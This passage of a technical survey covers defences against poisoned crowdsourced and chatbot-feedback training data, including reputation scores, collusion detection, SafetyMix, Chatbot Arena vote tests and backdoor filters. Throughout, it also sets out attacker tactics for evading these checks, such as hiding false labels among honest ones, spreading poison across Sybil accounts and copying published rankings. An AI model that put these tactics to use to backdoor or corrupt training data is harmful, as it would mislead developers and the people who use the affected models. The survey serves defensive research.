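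Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, distinguish attackers who know only their own tasks from those who also know the collector's method and everyone else's answers. Even attackers with the least knowledge can mix in correct answers to hide their false ones. Full knowledge lets an attacker choose the most damaging false answers, but it is hard to obtain unless the collector publishes individual answers.

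A malicious contributor who answers most tasks honestly is harder to detect but also does less damage, because each honest answer is a useful sample. If a contributor with 95% accuracy starts lying on 5% of tasks, their accuracy drops only to about 90%, and the sequential test above would usually clear them. In 100 samples, they would leave about five deliberate errors. That may not matter for a model's general accuracy, but 50 such contributors would together supply about 250 poisoned samples, enough for the gibberish backdoor.

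### Penalties for conflicts

Jagabathula and colleagues designed two reputation scores that don't assume saboteurs follow any particular pattern. Both scores use only the items that contributors disagree on. They assume that each item has two possible labels, that most contributors are honest, and that honest contributors are right more often than not. Saboteurs should then be in the minority unusually often.

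For each label given to a disputed item, the "soft" version divides a penalty of 1 equally among the people who gave that label. If four people call a review positive and one calls it negative, the four receive 0.25 each and the fifth receives 1. A contributor's score is their average penalty over all the disputed items they labelled.

Colluders can beat the soft version by outnumbering the honest contributors on each item, even if they are a small part of the workforce. In a hypothetical project, 100 honest contributors each label 50 reviews without error, so each of 1,000 reviews gets five honest labels. Six colluding accounts put the wrong label on all 1,000. The average soft penalty is 1/5 for each honest contributor and 1/6 for each colluder, so a collector who removed the contributors with the highest penalties would remove only honest ones.

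The "hard" version gives the whole penalty for each side of a disagreement to one person on that side. It spreads these penalties as evenly as possible, then adds up each person's total without averaging. The six colluders share 1,000 penalties, while the 100 honest contributors share another 1,000.

| | Honest contributor | Colluder |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews labelled | 50 | 1,000 |
| Soft penalty (average) | 0.20 | 0.17 |
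| Hard penalty (total) | 10 | About 167 |

The hard version uses totals, so it can be unfair to honest people who do a lot of work. If someone labelled 1,000 reviews with 5% accidental errors, and four other equally accurate people labelled each review, that person would be the only one to give the wrong label on about 40 of them and would receive all 40 penalties. Jagabathula's team recommends the hard version when saboteurs label many items and the soft version when they label few.

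On five real datasets, using these scores to remove up to ten workers improved the accuracy of the final labels by 9.8% on average across six ways of combining answers. The removed workers were unreliable, but nobody knows whether any of them meant to do harm.

Jagabathula's team also proved a limit on any method that uses only the labels. If honest workers never make mistakes, a group of saboteurs can choose answers that make it indistinguishable from an equally large group of honest workers. Without information from outside the labels, the collector can then do no better than choose at random which group to trust.

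### Patterns in who agrees with whom

Traganitis and Giannakis look for colluders by measuring how often pairs of contributors agree. If two people independently label reviews as positive or negative and each is right 90% of the time, they will agree on about 82% of reviews, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. Two accounts that share their answers will agree on nearly all reviews. Statisticians call these agreement rates second moments because each involves two contributors.

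Accurate people agree often too, so the method examines the whole table of rates and not single pairs:

1. Calculate how often each pair of contributors agrees on the items they both labelled.
2. Separate the table into a regular part and a few isolated irregularities. Under the Dawid–Skene model, an honest contributor's agreement with everyone else is a mixture of at most K² basic patterns, where K is the number of possible labels. For two labels, that means four patterns.
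3. Divide the contributors into two groups according to whose rates can be built from the same patterns.
4. Treat the larger group as honest or, if the collector has one trusted contributor, the group that includes that person.
5. Combine the suspected group's answers into a single vote and add it to the votes of the honest group.

With a trusted contributor, the method can in principle cope with a dishonest majority. Otherwise, more than half of the contributors must be honest. The method also assumes that honest contributors make independent errors and do better than chance, that more than K² of them have distinct error rates, and that adversaries can't see the honest contributors' answers.

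In the simulation with 60 contributors, the method found nearly all the colluders who answered perfectly on the items they did not attack, and its labels stayed accurate. It was less effective against colluders who made ordinary mistakes on those items. When these colluders attacked only a small share of the items, the method put all contributors in one group and detected no colluders. The researchers also added simulated adversaries to six real datasets. The method usually beat the alternatives, but on some datasets its accuracy dipped when only 10% of contributors were adversaries. This weakness is worrying because malicious contributors will probably be rarer than that in most projects.

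### When most contributors are adversarial

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) proves that a collector can find the good work even when honest people are in the minority. The collector has to rate some items personally, but the number doesn't grow with the size of the dataset. The result holds even if the adversaries collude and know exactly how the reliable raters behave.

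The approach assumes that the reliable raters form one large group that ranks items in roughly the same order. If they are 20% of all raters, there can be at most five separate groups of that size. The collector rates a few randomly chosen items and trusts the group that agrees best with those ratings. Most pairs of raters have rated no items in common, so a statistical method first estimates from all the ratings which items each rater would rank highest.

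Without the collector's own ratings, this would be impossible, because a group of adversaries could copy the reliable raters' behavior with the items shuffled, praising bad items as consistently as the reliable raters praise good ones.

Steinhardt and colleagues assume that the collector assigns items at random and that reliable raters make independent errors. These raters may be harsher or more lenient than the collector, as long as they rank items in about the same order. The collector should rate items after everyone else has finished, so that adversaries can't adapt to those ratings.

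The theorem says how the required work grows, up to unknown constants:

ratings per contributor ∝ 1 ÷ (β × α³ × ε⁴)

ratings by the collector ∝ log(1 ÷ (α × β × ε)) ÷ (β × ε²)

Here α is the share of reliable raters, β is the share of items the collector wants to keep, and ε is the acceptable loss in average quality on a scale from 0 to 1. With α at 20%, β at 50% and ε at 0.1, the formulas give about 900 ratings for the collector, which is feasible, but 2.5 million for each contributor, which isn't. The constants could change both figures greatly, and the paper says its requirement for contributors is probably higher than necessary. The theorem shows that a small amount of trusted work can make up for a dishonest majority, but it isn't a ready-made procedure for a labelling project.

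### Ratings on a numerical scale

A saboteur can shift the average of numerical ratings without giving an outlandish answer. A common method of combining such ratings gives each contributor a weight, calculates the weighted average for each item, then raises the weights of contributors whose ratings were close to the averages. Fang, Sun and colleagues tested this method in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021), using a dataset in which 38 workers had scored 700 texts for emotion from −100 to 100, with ten workers per text.

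The researchers added four malicious workers, about 10% of the total, with one of them on each of 60 targeted texts. The average error they reported, 93.69, is an average of squared changes, so the typical shift was its square root, about 9.7 points on the 200-point scale. That is a large effect for one malicious score among eleven.

The malicious workers kept their scores within the range of the honest ones and agreed with the honest workers on texts whose combined scores they had little chance of shifting. When they made up 20% of the workers, they earned higher weights than the honest workers did. However, they knew the method and every honest score, and the attack weakened when they could see fewer of those scores. Malicious workers who chose scores at random did much less damage.

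Fang's team tested two defences:

- **Median of weighted averages.** The collector sorts the scores for an item from lowest to highest, divides them into groups, takes the weighted average of each group, and uses the median of those averages. With equal weights, the scores 8, 10, 12, 14, 16 and 70 in three groups give averages of 9, 13 and 43, so the result is 13. The ordinary average would be about 22.
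- **Removing the most influential workers.** The collector calculates how much the results would change without each worker and removes those whose absence would change them most.

Removing influential workers and using the median both reduced the error. Removing workers reduced it more, but the collector has to know how many workers are malicious, and the defence may remove an honest expert who is right when others are wrong. The median defence doesn't require that number, but it doesn't identify the malicious workers, so they stay in the project. It also becomes less effective as their number grows. With 30% malicious workers in a dataset of temperature forecasts, the average squared error under the median defence was still 14.57, a typical error of about 3.8 degrees.

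### Answers copied from a language model

Contributors who copy from a language model can have the same effect as colluders, even if they have never met, because those who ask the same model will make many of the same mistakes. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study which estimated that up to 40% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models on a summarising task. Most of these workers are probably careless rather than malicious. Programs that detect machine-written text can't help with multiple-choice tasks, because the answers contain no prose.

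Zhang's method gives contributors credit only for agreement that a language model's answers can't explain. The collector has a model answer the questions, then groups the questions by the model's answer. Within each group, the collector measures how often two contributors agree on the same question and subtracts how often one contributor's answer to a question matches the other's answer to a different question.

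Suppose the model prefers reply A in each of 100 comparisons. Two contributors who copied the model both answer A every time. Their answers match 100% of the time on the same question, but also 100% of the time across different questions, so they score zero. Two honest contributors each choose A on 60 comparisons and B on 40, and they agree on 80. Across different questions, their answers would match 52% of the time by chance, so they score 80 − 52 = 28 points.

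Real datasets don't record who cheated, so Zhang's team replaced some contributors in existing datasets with simulated cheats. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% nearly always chose the most common label. The next table gives the chance that a randomly chosen original contributor scored better than a randomly chosen cheat. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

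| Score | Preference comparisons | Toxicity labels |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Same questions minus different questions | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| The same, within groups sorted by the model's answer | 0.85 | 0.91 |

Allowing for the model's answers helped most with preference data and only slightly with toxicity labels. It also made bad results less likely. In the worst tenth of trials on preference data, Dawid–Skene scored 0.41 or less, so it tended to rank cheats above the original contributors. The new score stayed above 0.77 in nine trials out of ten. When no contributors copied a model, Dawid–Skene often did better than the new score.

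The method worked reliably only when the collector's answers came from the same model that contributors were copying, so the collector has to guess which model that is. The experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. If a newer model gives the same answers as careful people on nearly every question, honest contributors will add little beyond the model's answers and will also score close to zero.

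The method offers little protection against someone who first works out the right answer and then decides when to submit the model's answer instead. Zhang and colleagues regard this as malicious behaviour rather than a shortcut, and conclude that detecting it may require checking many answers against known ones.

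## Judging a contributor by all of their examples

Gold questions need known answers, and agreement scores need several people to do the same task. The collector often has neither. For example, a chatbot user may rate a reply that nobody else has seen, or a paid expert may answer a question that nobody else attempts. The collector can then use a trained classifier to predict a label for each example, and check whether the contributor gave the same label.

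A single mismatch is weak evidence, because classifiers and honest contributors both make mistakes. Checks that ignore labels and look for odd or low-quality text can do even worse. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test in which 100 poisoned examples were mixed with 5,040 clean ones from a mathematics dataset. The test used three programs that search for unusual text and a language model that judged quality, and most set-ups found none of the poisoned examples. But someone who submits many bad examples gives the collector many chances to notice, and the weak evidence from each example adds up.

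### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose a classifier disagrees with 10% of honest labels and 60% of malicious ones. A collector who deletes every label that the classifier disputes gets a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 10%. If each contributor has submitted ten labels, the collector can instead count disagreements per person. An honest contributor averages one and a malicious contributor averages six, so a limit of four separates most of them. The chance of exactly i disagreements in n labels is

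C(n, i) × d^i × (1 − d)^(n − i)

where d is the contributor's disagreement rate and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i labels from n. Adding up the chances for four to ten disagreements gives a recall of about 94.5% and a false-positive rate of 1.3%.

The next table shows the chance of a flag at different limits, including for malicious contributors who lie on only some of their labels.

| Disagreements needed for a flag | Honest | Lies on every label | Lies on half | Lies on a tenth |
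|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 26.4% | 99.8% | 91.4% | 45.6% |
| 3 or more | 7.0% | 98.8% | 73.8% | 18.0% |
| 4 or more | 1.3% | 94.5% | 48.6% | 5.0% |
| 5 or more | 0.2% | 83.4% | 24.9% | 1.0% |

Counting disagreements works because the gap between the two averages grows in proportion to the number of labels, while the random variation around each average grows only with the square root of that number. Increasing the labels per contributor from 10 to 40 widens the gap from 5 disagreements to 20 but only doubles the variation.

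The gain in precision is large when malicious contributors are rare. If 50 of 10,000 contributors are malicious and each contributor submitted ten labels, deleting disputed labels removes 300 labels from malicious contributors and 9,950 from honest ones, a precision of 3%. Flagging contributors with four or more disputed labels catches 47 malicious contributors and about 127 honest ones, a precision of 27%.

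The method is much weaker against someone who lies on one label in ten. That person's disagreement rate is only 15%, compared with 10% for an honest contributor, and recall at the same limit falls to about 5%. To reach the original error rates, the collector would need roughly 600 labels from each contributor, but an attacker with enough Sybil accounts can divide the poisoned labels among them so that each account supplies fewer than that.

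The calculation also assumes that every honest contributor has the same disagreement rate. Suppose the classifier handles one dialect badly and disagrees with 30% of the labels from people who write in it. Each of them then has a 35% chance of being flagged. If they make up 5% of honest contributors, the overall false-positive rate more than doubles, to about 3%. Fleisig and colleagues found a related problem when they tested methods for removing spammers from subjective labelling tasks. The methods worked best when they removed fewer than about 2% to 4% of the annotators. Beyond that, detection became less accurate and the remaining labels no longer showed the full range of opinion.

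### The SafetyMix experiments

The main study of this approach is by Ju and colleagues, who built a test called SafetyMix for chatbots that learn from the public. Simulated contributors labeled messages as safe or unsafe. The messages came from a pool of 30,000 that crowd workers had written for earlier research, half of them in ordinary language and half worded to fool a classifier. Each contributor had about ten messages. Half of the contributors were honest "helpers" and half were malicious "trolls", whose labels the team corrupted. The ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

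To judge the labels without a trusted reference set, the researchers used cross-validation:

1. They divided the training data into several parts and trained a model on all but one of them.
2. That model predicted the labels in the part left out. They repeated this until every example had a prediction from a model that had not trained on it.
3. They compared each prediction with the contributor's label.
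4. They removed suspicious data and trained a final classifier on the rest.

A lie that many contributors share could still mislead all of these models, as in the kettle example.

The methods differed in what they removed. Per-example removal deleted each label that differed from the prediction. Per-user removal deleted everything from contributors whose share of disagreements exceeded a limit. A combined method deleted the worst contributors entirely, then deleted disputed examples from everyone else. The last method used a soft score:

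score = α × f + (1 − α) × g

Here f is the probability that the model gives to the contributor's label, and g is the average of f over the contributor's other examples. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much f counts relative to g. The method removes examples whose score is too low.

Suppose α is 0.5 and the limit is 0.5. A contributor with an excellent record (g = 0.9) submits a label that the model finds unlikely (f = 0.3). The score is 0.6, so the label stays. Another contributor with a poor record (g = 0.25) submits a label that the model finds plausible (f = 0.6). The score is about 0.43, so the label is removed, even though the model found it more likely than the first label.

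The table gives the final classifier's error rate on 1,000 correctly labelled messages. "Best per-example method" is the best of three methods, one of which flipped disputed labels instead of deleting them.

| Simulated trolls | No removal | Best per-example method | Per-user | Combined | Soft score | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
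| Flip 80%, on hard messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Mark everything safe | 21% | 16% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Mark everything unsafe | 22% | 17% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Label mostly at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Submit only unsafe messages, marked safe | 21% | 21% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |
| None | 4% | 4% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |

Against ordinary trolls, the combined method cut the error rate from 31% to 12%. No per-example method came as close to the 8% achieved by perfect removal. Per-user removal alone left an error rate of 23%, worse than the best per-example method, probably because it deleted the trolls' correct labels too and missed the false labels of those who stayed under the limit. The contributor's record helped most when combined with a check on each example, but it gave no advantage against people who labelled mostly at random.

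For ordinary trolls, the methods had the following precision and recall on individual examples.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Per-example | 57% | 68% |
| Per-user | 67% | 69% |
| Combined | 54% | 83% |
| Soft score | 52% | 95% |

These precision figures are low for data this bad. About 40% of the labels were false, so deleting examples at random would have had a precision of at least 40%. If the figures are for false labels, the combined method deleted nearly half of the correct labels along with 83% of the false ones, which was worth doing when so many labels were wrong. At the same error rates, precision would be below 1% in a project where 0.5% of contributors were malicious. A collector would set stricter limits in such a project. When SafetyMix contained no trolls, the combined method raised the error rate only from 4% to 5%.

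The experiments were also very small, each using 200 training examples from about 20 contributors, plus 24 examples for choosing settings. The team kept them small because the task would otherwise have been easy. The results are averages of five or ten runs, and differences of a few percentage points between methods may not hold elsewhere. The larger finding, that a contributor's record adds useful information to a check on each example, appeared with four of the six kinds of troll.

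### Trolls who defeat the comparison

Ju and colleagues define "gaslight trolls" as contributors who submit only unsafe messages, word them deceptively, and mark them all as safe. No removal method helped against them. Training on all the data gave an error rate of 21%, and the three user-based removal methods raised it to 28–38%.

Part of the reason may be that the data contained no deceptive messages with correct labels. The honest contributors submitted ordinary language, so the models could learn about deceptive messages only from the trolls and often predicted the same false labels. It is harder to explain why the final error rate rose to 38% after per-user removal deleted 63% of the false labels and no correct ones. The paper gives no reason, and in such small experiments the result may partly depend on which messages remained.

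Many real contributors choose both the content and the label, or supply text with no label, so they can behave like gaslight trolls. A collector could train the classifier on outside data that includes correctly labelled examples of the deceptive kind. Assigning items at random would also help, because honest contributors would then label some of the hard ones.

### Tests on real chatbot users

The same team tried the soft score on 527 messages that members of the public had sent to BlenderBot 3, taken from 81 conversations. Three crowd workers judged whether each message was a good response, and the majority vote set its label. The researchers used a safety classifier from earlier work instead of cross-validation, so the suspect messages did not influence it. They scored each message by combining the classifier's result for that message with the average for the same person's other messages.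 For several values of the weight α, this gave better precision and recall than judging each message separately.

This supports the SafetyMix result on real behaviour, but the target was poor-quality messages, which a person can send without wanting to corrupt a model.

A year later, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. They trained a reward model to judge single replies, using 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions to BlenderBot 3's replies. They then removed all the feedback from users who disagreed too often with cross-validated predictions and retrained the model. Its accuracy rose from 80.7% to 82.0%.

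That is a much smaller gain than in SafetyMix. The public probably gave far fewer false ratings than the simulated trolls did, and there was little evidence about each person. About 19% of the conversations contained any reactions, and those had roughly two reactions each. Paying for better labels helped far more. A reward model trained on 22,928 ratings from crowd workers was 88.8% accurate, and adding the filtered public feedback to those ratings raised its accuracy to 89.2%.

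The researchers also warn against judging feedback by how people treat the chatbot. They classed a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and about a quarter of conversations met that threshold. Of the replies that users liked, crowd workers rated 80.9% as good in adversarial conversations, compared with 91.7% in ordinary ones. Much of the feedback in adversarial conversations therefore seems sincere, and deleting all of it would lose useful data.

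### Adding up surprising votes

A collector who has many earlier votes on the same comparison can measure how surprising a new vote is without training a classifier. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes such a test for a website where visitors compare replies from two unnamed models, and whose operators rank the models by the votes. A vote counts as 1 if the second model in the pair wins and 0 if the first one does. For each new vote, the operators calculate

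p = (1 + earlier votes at least as high) ÷ (1 + all earlier votes on that pair)

They then use Fisher's method to combine the p-values of a visitor's votes, adding up −2 × ln(p) over all the votes. They flag the visitor if the total is higher than chance would normally produce.

Suppose a visitor votes for the second model, which has won only 10% of earlier votes. The vote adds 4.6 to the visitor's total. At the stricter of the two settings tested, the limit after a single vote is 7.8, so this vote alone is not enough for a flag. After ten equally surprising votes, the total is 46 and the limit is 35, so the test flags the visitor. The test runs at five randomly chosen points in the first 100 votes, which makes it harder for visitors to time their bad votes.

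As written, the formula counts unusual votes in only one direction. A vote for the first model always has a p of 1 and adds nothing, however unusual it is. To count those votes too, a collector who uses the test would need to run it a second time with the models' order reversed.

The researchers checked the test on 25 visitors whose prompts were plainly abnormal, such as "hi" 100 times, and 25 who seemed normal. The stricter setting flagged 13 of the abnormal visitors and one of the normal ones. The abnormal visitors it missed behaved normally some of the time. A false-positive rate of 4% would be a serious problem in a large project, although 25 normal visitors are too few to measure the rate well. *SciArena* (2025), a newer site for comparing answers to scientific questions, adopted the same test.

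The limit can be much stricter when each account has many votes. *3D Arena* (2025), a site where people compare computer-generated 3D models, flags an account only if its pattern of agreement with other voters would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of arising normally. It flagged 31 of 8,096 accounts. If honest votes were independent, a limit this strict would wrongly flag fewer than one honest account in a group that size, but the number of dishonest accounts it missed is unknown.

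The main way to evade these tests is to imitate honest contributors. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated attackers who voted for one model whenever it appeared. A test on their whole voting record could detect them if they voted at random in comparisons without that model, but they easily escaped if they followed the site's published ranking in those comparisons. The researchers suggested publishing a slightly altered ranking, so that imitators would copy its errors. Larger alterations caught more attackers but made the ranking less useful to everyone else. Data collectors don't usually publish a ranking, but this helps them only a little, because an attacker can hide about as well by answering sincerely whenever the target isn't involved.

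### One trust score or several

Deleting a malicious contributor's work wastes information if that person is wrong consistently. Someone who always picks the worse of two replies reveals the better one every time. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each contributor a trust value that can be negative:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−t × (R(A) − R(B))))

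R is the estimated quality of each option and t is the contributor's trust value. If option A's R is one point higher than option B's, a contributor with a t of 2 will prefer A 88% of the time, compared with 50% for a t of 0 and 12% for a t of −2. Training estimates the qualities and trust values together, so unreliable contributors lose influence and the votes of consistent liars count in reverse. The contributors don't have to judge the same pairs.

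The same data would fit equally well if all the qualities and trust values changed sign, which would make the liars look honest. The method therefore needs more reliable contributors than adversarial ones. In simulations that met this condition, it chose the right signs about 99% of the time. The tests used simulated robots and other control tasks with artificial contributors, so its usefulness for language-model data is unproven. Someone who lies only occasionally would still have a positive trust value.

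A single trust value for each contributor, such as a score on gold questions, can miss lies about one narrow topic such as the kettle. In *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) study contributors who are honest on most topics and biased on a few. They prove that if most contributors are biased on a topic, no method can recover the truth about it from contributors' answers alone.

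The remedy is to check some answers against the truth and learn how far to trust each contributor on each kind of item. In a simulation where 80% of contributors were adversarial, this method recovered the right answers, while taking the median did worse than a plain average. Random checks would seldom fall on a narrow topic, so a collector who can guess which topics an attacker might want to influence should check answers on those topics.

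### The theory of untrusted batches

Theorists have worked out how much a collector can gain from knowing which samples came from the same person. Suppose half of all product reviews are positive, and a tenth of contributors want to inflate that share. If the collector pools the reviews without keeping track of who sent them, the malicious contributors can raise the measured share from 50% to 55% by submitting only positive reviews.

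Now suppose the collector keeps each person's 100 reviews together. Most honest batches will contain between 40 and 60 positive reviews, so a batch of 100 positive ones stands out. To stay hidden, malicious contributors can each make about 60 of their reviews positive, which raises the overall positive share only to 51%. With 10,000 reviews per person, most honest batches will be between 49% and 51% positive, and an attack that stays hidden can raise the overall share by only about 0.1 percentage points.

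Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, prove a general version of this. A collector wants to estimate how often each of several outcomes occurs, and the best achievable error is approximately

η + ε/√k

where ε is the share of malicious contributors, k is the number of samples from each contributor, and η is how far honest contributors may differ from the overall pattern. A hundred times as many samples per person cuts the second term to a tenth. More contributors can't do this, since the limit holds even if their number is infinite. More data of any kind does nothing about η, because an attacker can always hide within the normal differences between honest people.

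The proof that a collector can reach this error assumes that fewer than one contributor in 900 is malicious, though slightly higher shares would also be possible, according to the paper. The running time of the paper's first algorithm doubles with each additional possible outcome, which makes it impractical for data as varied as text. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) made the computation manageable for larger problems in exchange for a somewhat larger error, and *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020) introduced a faster and simpler method.

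Training a classifier is a different problem from estimating frequencies, but grouping helps there too. An older result says that an attacker who can alter a share ε of one large pool of samples can keep a model's error at ε/(1 − ε) or more, however much data there is. With 10% of the samples, that is 11%. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, show that a collector who keeps the sources apart can do better, as long as fewer than half of them are malicious:

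1. For each pair of contributors, find the model whose error rate differs most between the two people's data. That difference is the distance between them.
2. Trust a contributor whose data is close to that of at least half of the others.
3. Train on all the data from trusted contributors.

Honest contributors pass because their data is similar. A malicious contributor who passes must be close to at least one honest person, because honest people are the majority, so the poison can't change the model's error much. The collector doesn't need to know how many contributors are malicious. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the extra error compared with the best possible model is

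1/√(h × k) + ε/√k

where h is the number of honest contributors. The first term is the ordinary cost of having limited data, and the second is the cost of the attack.

Konstantinov and colleagues also prove that a collector who merges everyone's data before training loses this protection, even if the attacker controls only a fixed group of contributors. If the share of malicious contributors stays the same, recruiting more people can't remove the damage, and each person has to supply more samples instead. Caps on samples per account make Sybil attacks harder, but they also limit how much of this damage can be removed.

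The constants in the guarantee can make it worthless in practice. With 10,000 contributors, 100 samples each, and a tenth of the contributors malicious, one part of the full formula alone allows 47 percentage points of extra error. Reducing that part to one point would take about 220,000 samples per contributor. If only 0.5% of contributors are malicious, the same part is about 2.3 points with 100 samples each. These are worst-case limits, and a real attack may do much less harm.

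The theory also assumes that each honest contributor draws samples independently from the same source. This is nearly true when items are assigned at random, but not when chatbot users each talk about their own interests. Finally, a small average error doesn't protect against a backdoor. If 0.5% of contributors are malicious and each contributor provides 100 samples, ε/√k is 0.05%, or 500 samples in a million. Souly's gibberish backdoor needed 250 documents.

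### Training without identifying anyone

A collector can also use the link between samples and contributors without deciding who is malicious. Dawson, Umer and Polikar (2022), in *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks*, propose training a separate model for each contributor:

1. Take one contributor's items with their labels.
2. Add everyone else's items without their labels, and train a model on both. Methods for this kind of mixed data let the model learn from the unlabelled items too.
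3. Repeat for every contributor.
4. To classify a new item, ask all the models and combine their answers, for example by majority vote.

If one contributor has put a sticker on pictures of stop signs and labelled them as speed limit signs, only that contributor's model learns to connect the sticker with the false label. The other models ignore the sticker and outvote that model.

The team tested this on handwritten digits, small photographs of objects, and traffic signs, each time with five contributors, of whom one to three were malicious. Each malicious contributor supplied 10% of the data, and put a visible trigger and the same false label on every image they supplied. The table shows accuracy on images with the trigger when one contributor was malicious.

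| Dataset | One model trained on everything | One model per contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 9.8% | 97.1% |
| Objects | 12.3% | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs | 0.5% | 97.6% |

Accuracy on clean digits dropped slightly, from 99.0% to 97.6%. It rose on the other two datasets, but the researchers used a different kind of model and training for those, so the defence may not have caused the increase.

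The defence still worked when three of the five contributors were malicious, with about 97% accuracy on traffic signs carrying any of the triggers. But the three attackers used different triggers and different false labels, so each trigger fooled only one of the five models. If all three had shared a trigger and a label, they would probably have won the vote. One person with three Sybil accounts could easily arrange that, and the team didn't test it.

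How a system combines its models also matters. *Among Us* (2026) studied language-model systems with some malicious models. Systems that passed each question to one chosen model gave wrong answers to some questions they had previously answered correctly. With voting, several malicious models would at least have to give the same wrong answer to change the result.

Contributor-aware training is the better choice when a few large contributors each supply enough data to train a useful model, as when a developer buys labels from five outside firms. It works without any knowledge of what the trigger looks like, and it keeps all the honest data. Because it doesn't involve accusing anyone, it also suits cases where a false accusation would do serious harm, such as a long-term contract with a supplier.

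With thousands of small contributors, the developer would have to put people into groups and train a model for each group. Fifty malicious contributors can affect at most 50 groups, so with 101 groups at least 51 models would be unaffected, and they would win every vote on which they agreed. But the developer would have to train and run 101 models, each with about 1% of the labels, and any weakness from training on so few labels would affect honest inputs too. With this many contributors, removing the suspicious ones and training one model is usually more practical.

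Voting also requires answers that can match. It works for categories such as "safe" and "unsafe", but two language models rarely write the same paragraph. If a chatbot is trained on written demonstrations, the collector could use separate models to check labels or ratings, but would still have to decide which demonstrations to keep.

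## Screening individual samples

A collector has to examine the samples themselves to decide which written demonstrations to keep, and the same is true of web text by unknown authors. Several filters caught more than 95% of the poisoned samples in published tests. But each filter relies on an assumption about how poisoned samples differ from clean ones, and it can fail badly when that assumption is wrong.

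### Why every filter needs an assumption

Suppose a dataset of hotel reviews includes 50 that mention one small hotel, and all 50 are positive. The hotel may be excellent, or its owner may have planted the reviews. Either way, a model trained on them will learn to associate the hotel's name with praise, and a screener can't tell from the texts alone which explanation is right.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that any backdoor trigger is a feature that predicts a label, as is every useful pattern in clean data. To illustrate this, they pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and kept the label "cat". The trained model was then more likely to answer "cat" when a hat was added to a picture of something else. The altered pictures were fairly realistic and correctly labelled, so a filter had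 no obvious basis for flagging them.

Some triggers exist without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model label the picture "tennis ball", and *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports similar patterns in other image classifiers trained on clean data.

Detection is still possible, but only for a collector who assumes something about the clean data or the attack. Khaddaj's team assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset, and define strength as

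strength = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Here g(k) is how strongly, on average, a model favours the given label on an example with the feature, after training on k other examples that have it. A feature is strong if training on one more example with it changes the model's answers a lot. The filter estimates each feature's strength and removes the examples that carry the strongest one. If the backdoor isn't the strongest feature, some natural feature would make a better trigger, and the filter has no basis for singling out the planted one.

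In a clean dataset, however, the strongest feature is legitimate. The paper's example of a strong feature is a rare dog breed, since each extra photograph quickly improves accuracy on that breed. A filter that removes the examples with the strongest feature could therefore delete rare examples that the model needs.

Other filters make different assumptions and need different things from the collector.

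| Type of filter | What the collector needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Representations | A model that turns samples into lists of numbers | Poisoned samples form a separate group |
| Training trajectory | A trial model trained on the suspect data | The model learns poisoned samples in a different pattern |
| Data attribution | Known bad examples and a model's gradients | Hidden poison pushes a model the same way as the known examples |
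| Agreement between rankings | Pretrained image and text models | Effective poison leaves a repeated pattern |
| Language-model judge | A capable model and a description of the problem | The harm is visible in the text |
| Human inspection | Reviewers' time | The harm is visible to a person |

### Comparing samples inside a model

A representation is a list of numbers that a model computes from a sample while producing its answer. Similar samples usually have similar representations. Activation clustering divides the representations for each label into two groups and checks how clearly they separate. A clear separation suggests that one of the groups is poisoned.

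The spectral signatures method gives each sample a score instead:

1. Take all the samples with one label and compute their representations.
2. Subtract the average representation, m, from each of them.
3. Find the direction, v, in which the results vary most.
4. Score each sample by how far its representation, r, lies from the average in that direction: score = ((r − m) · v)²
5. Remove the samples with the highest scores, then repeat for the next label.

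A made-up example with two numbers per representation shows why this can work. Among clean samples, the first number has a variance of 2 and the second a variance of 1. The poisoned samples are the same except that their second number is 10 higher. If 5% of the samples are poisoned, the variance of the second number rises to 1 + 10² × 0.05 × 0.95, or 5.75, which is larger than the variance of the first. The method therefore scores samples on the second number, and poisoned samples score about 91 on average and clean ones about 1.25.

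If only 0.1% of samples are poisoned, the second number's variance is about 1.1, still below the first number's 2, so the method examines the first number, where poisoned samples are no different from clean ones. SPECTRE, a later method, reduces this problem by first adjusting for the ordinary variation among clean samples. In the example, this would bring both clean variances to 1, so the second number's 1.1 could stand out. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) lists SPECTRE among the methods that need clean data. It also points out that both spectral methods need an estimate of the share of poison to decide how many samples to remove, and that collectors rarely have one.

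The representations usually come from a model trained on the suspect data. Training that model is slow, and it may already have learned the poison by the time it is used for screening. Before the first training run, a collector can instead use a pretrained encoder, which is a model someone else trained to turn text or images into representations. Draganov and colleagues did this with an openly available sentence encoder.

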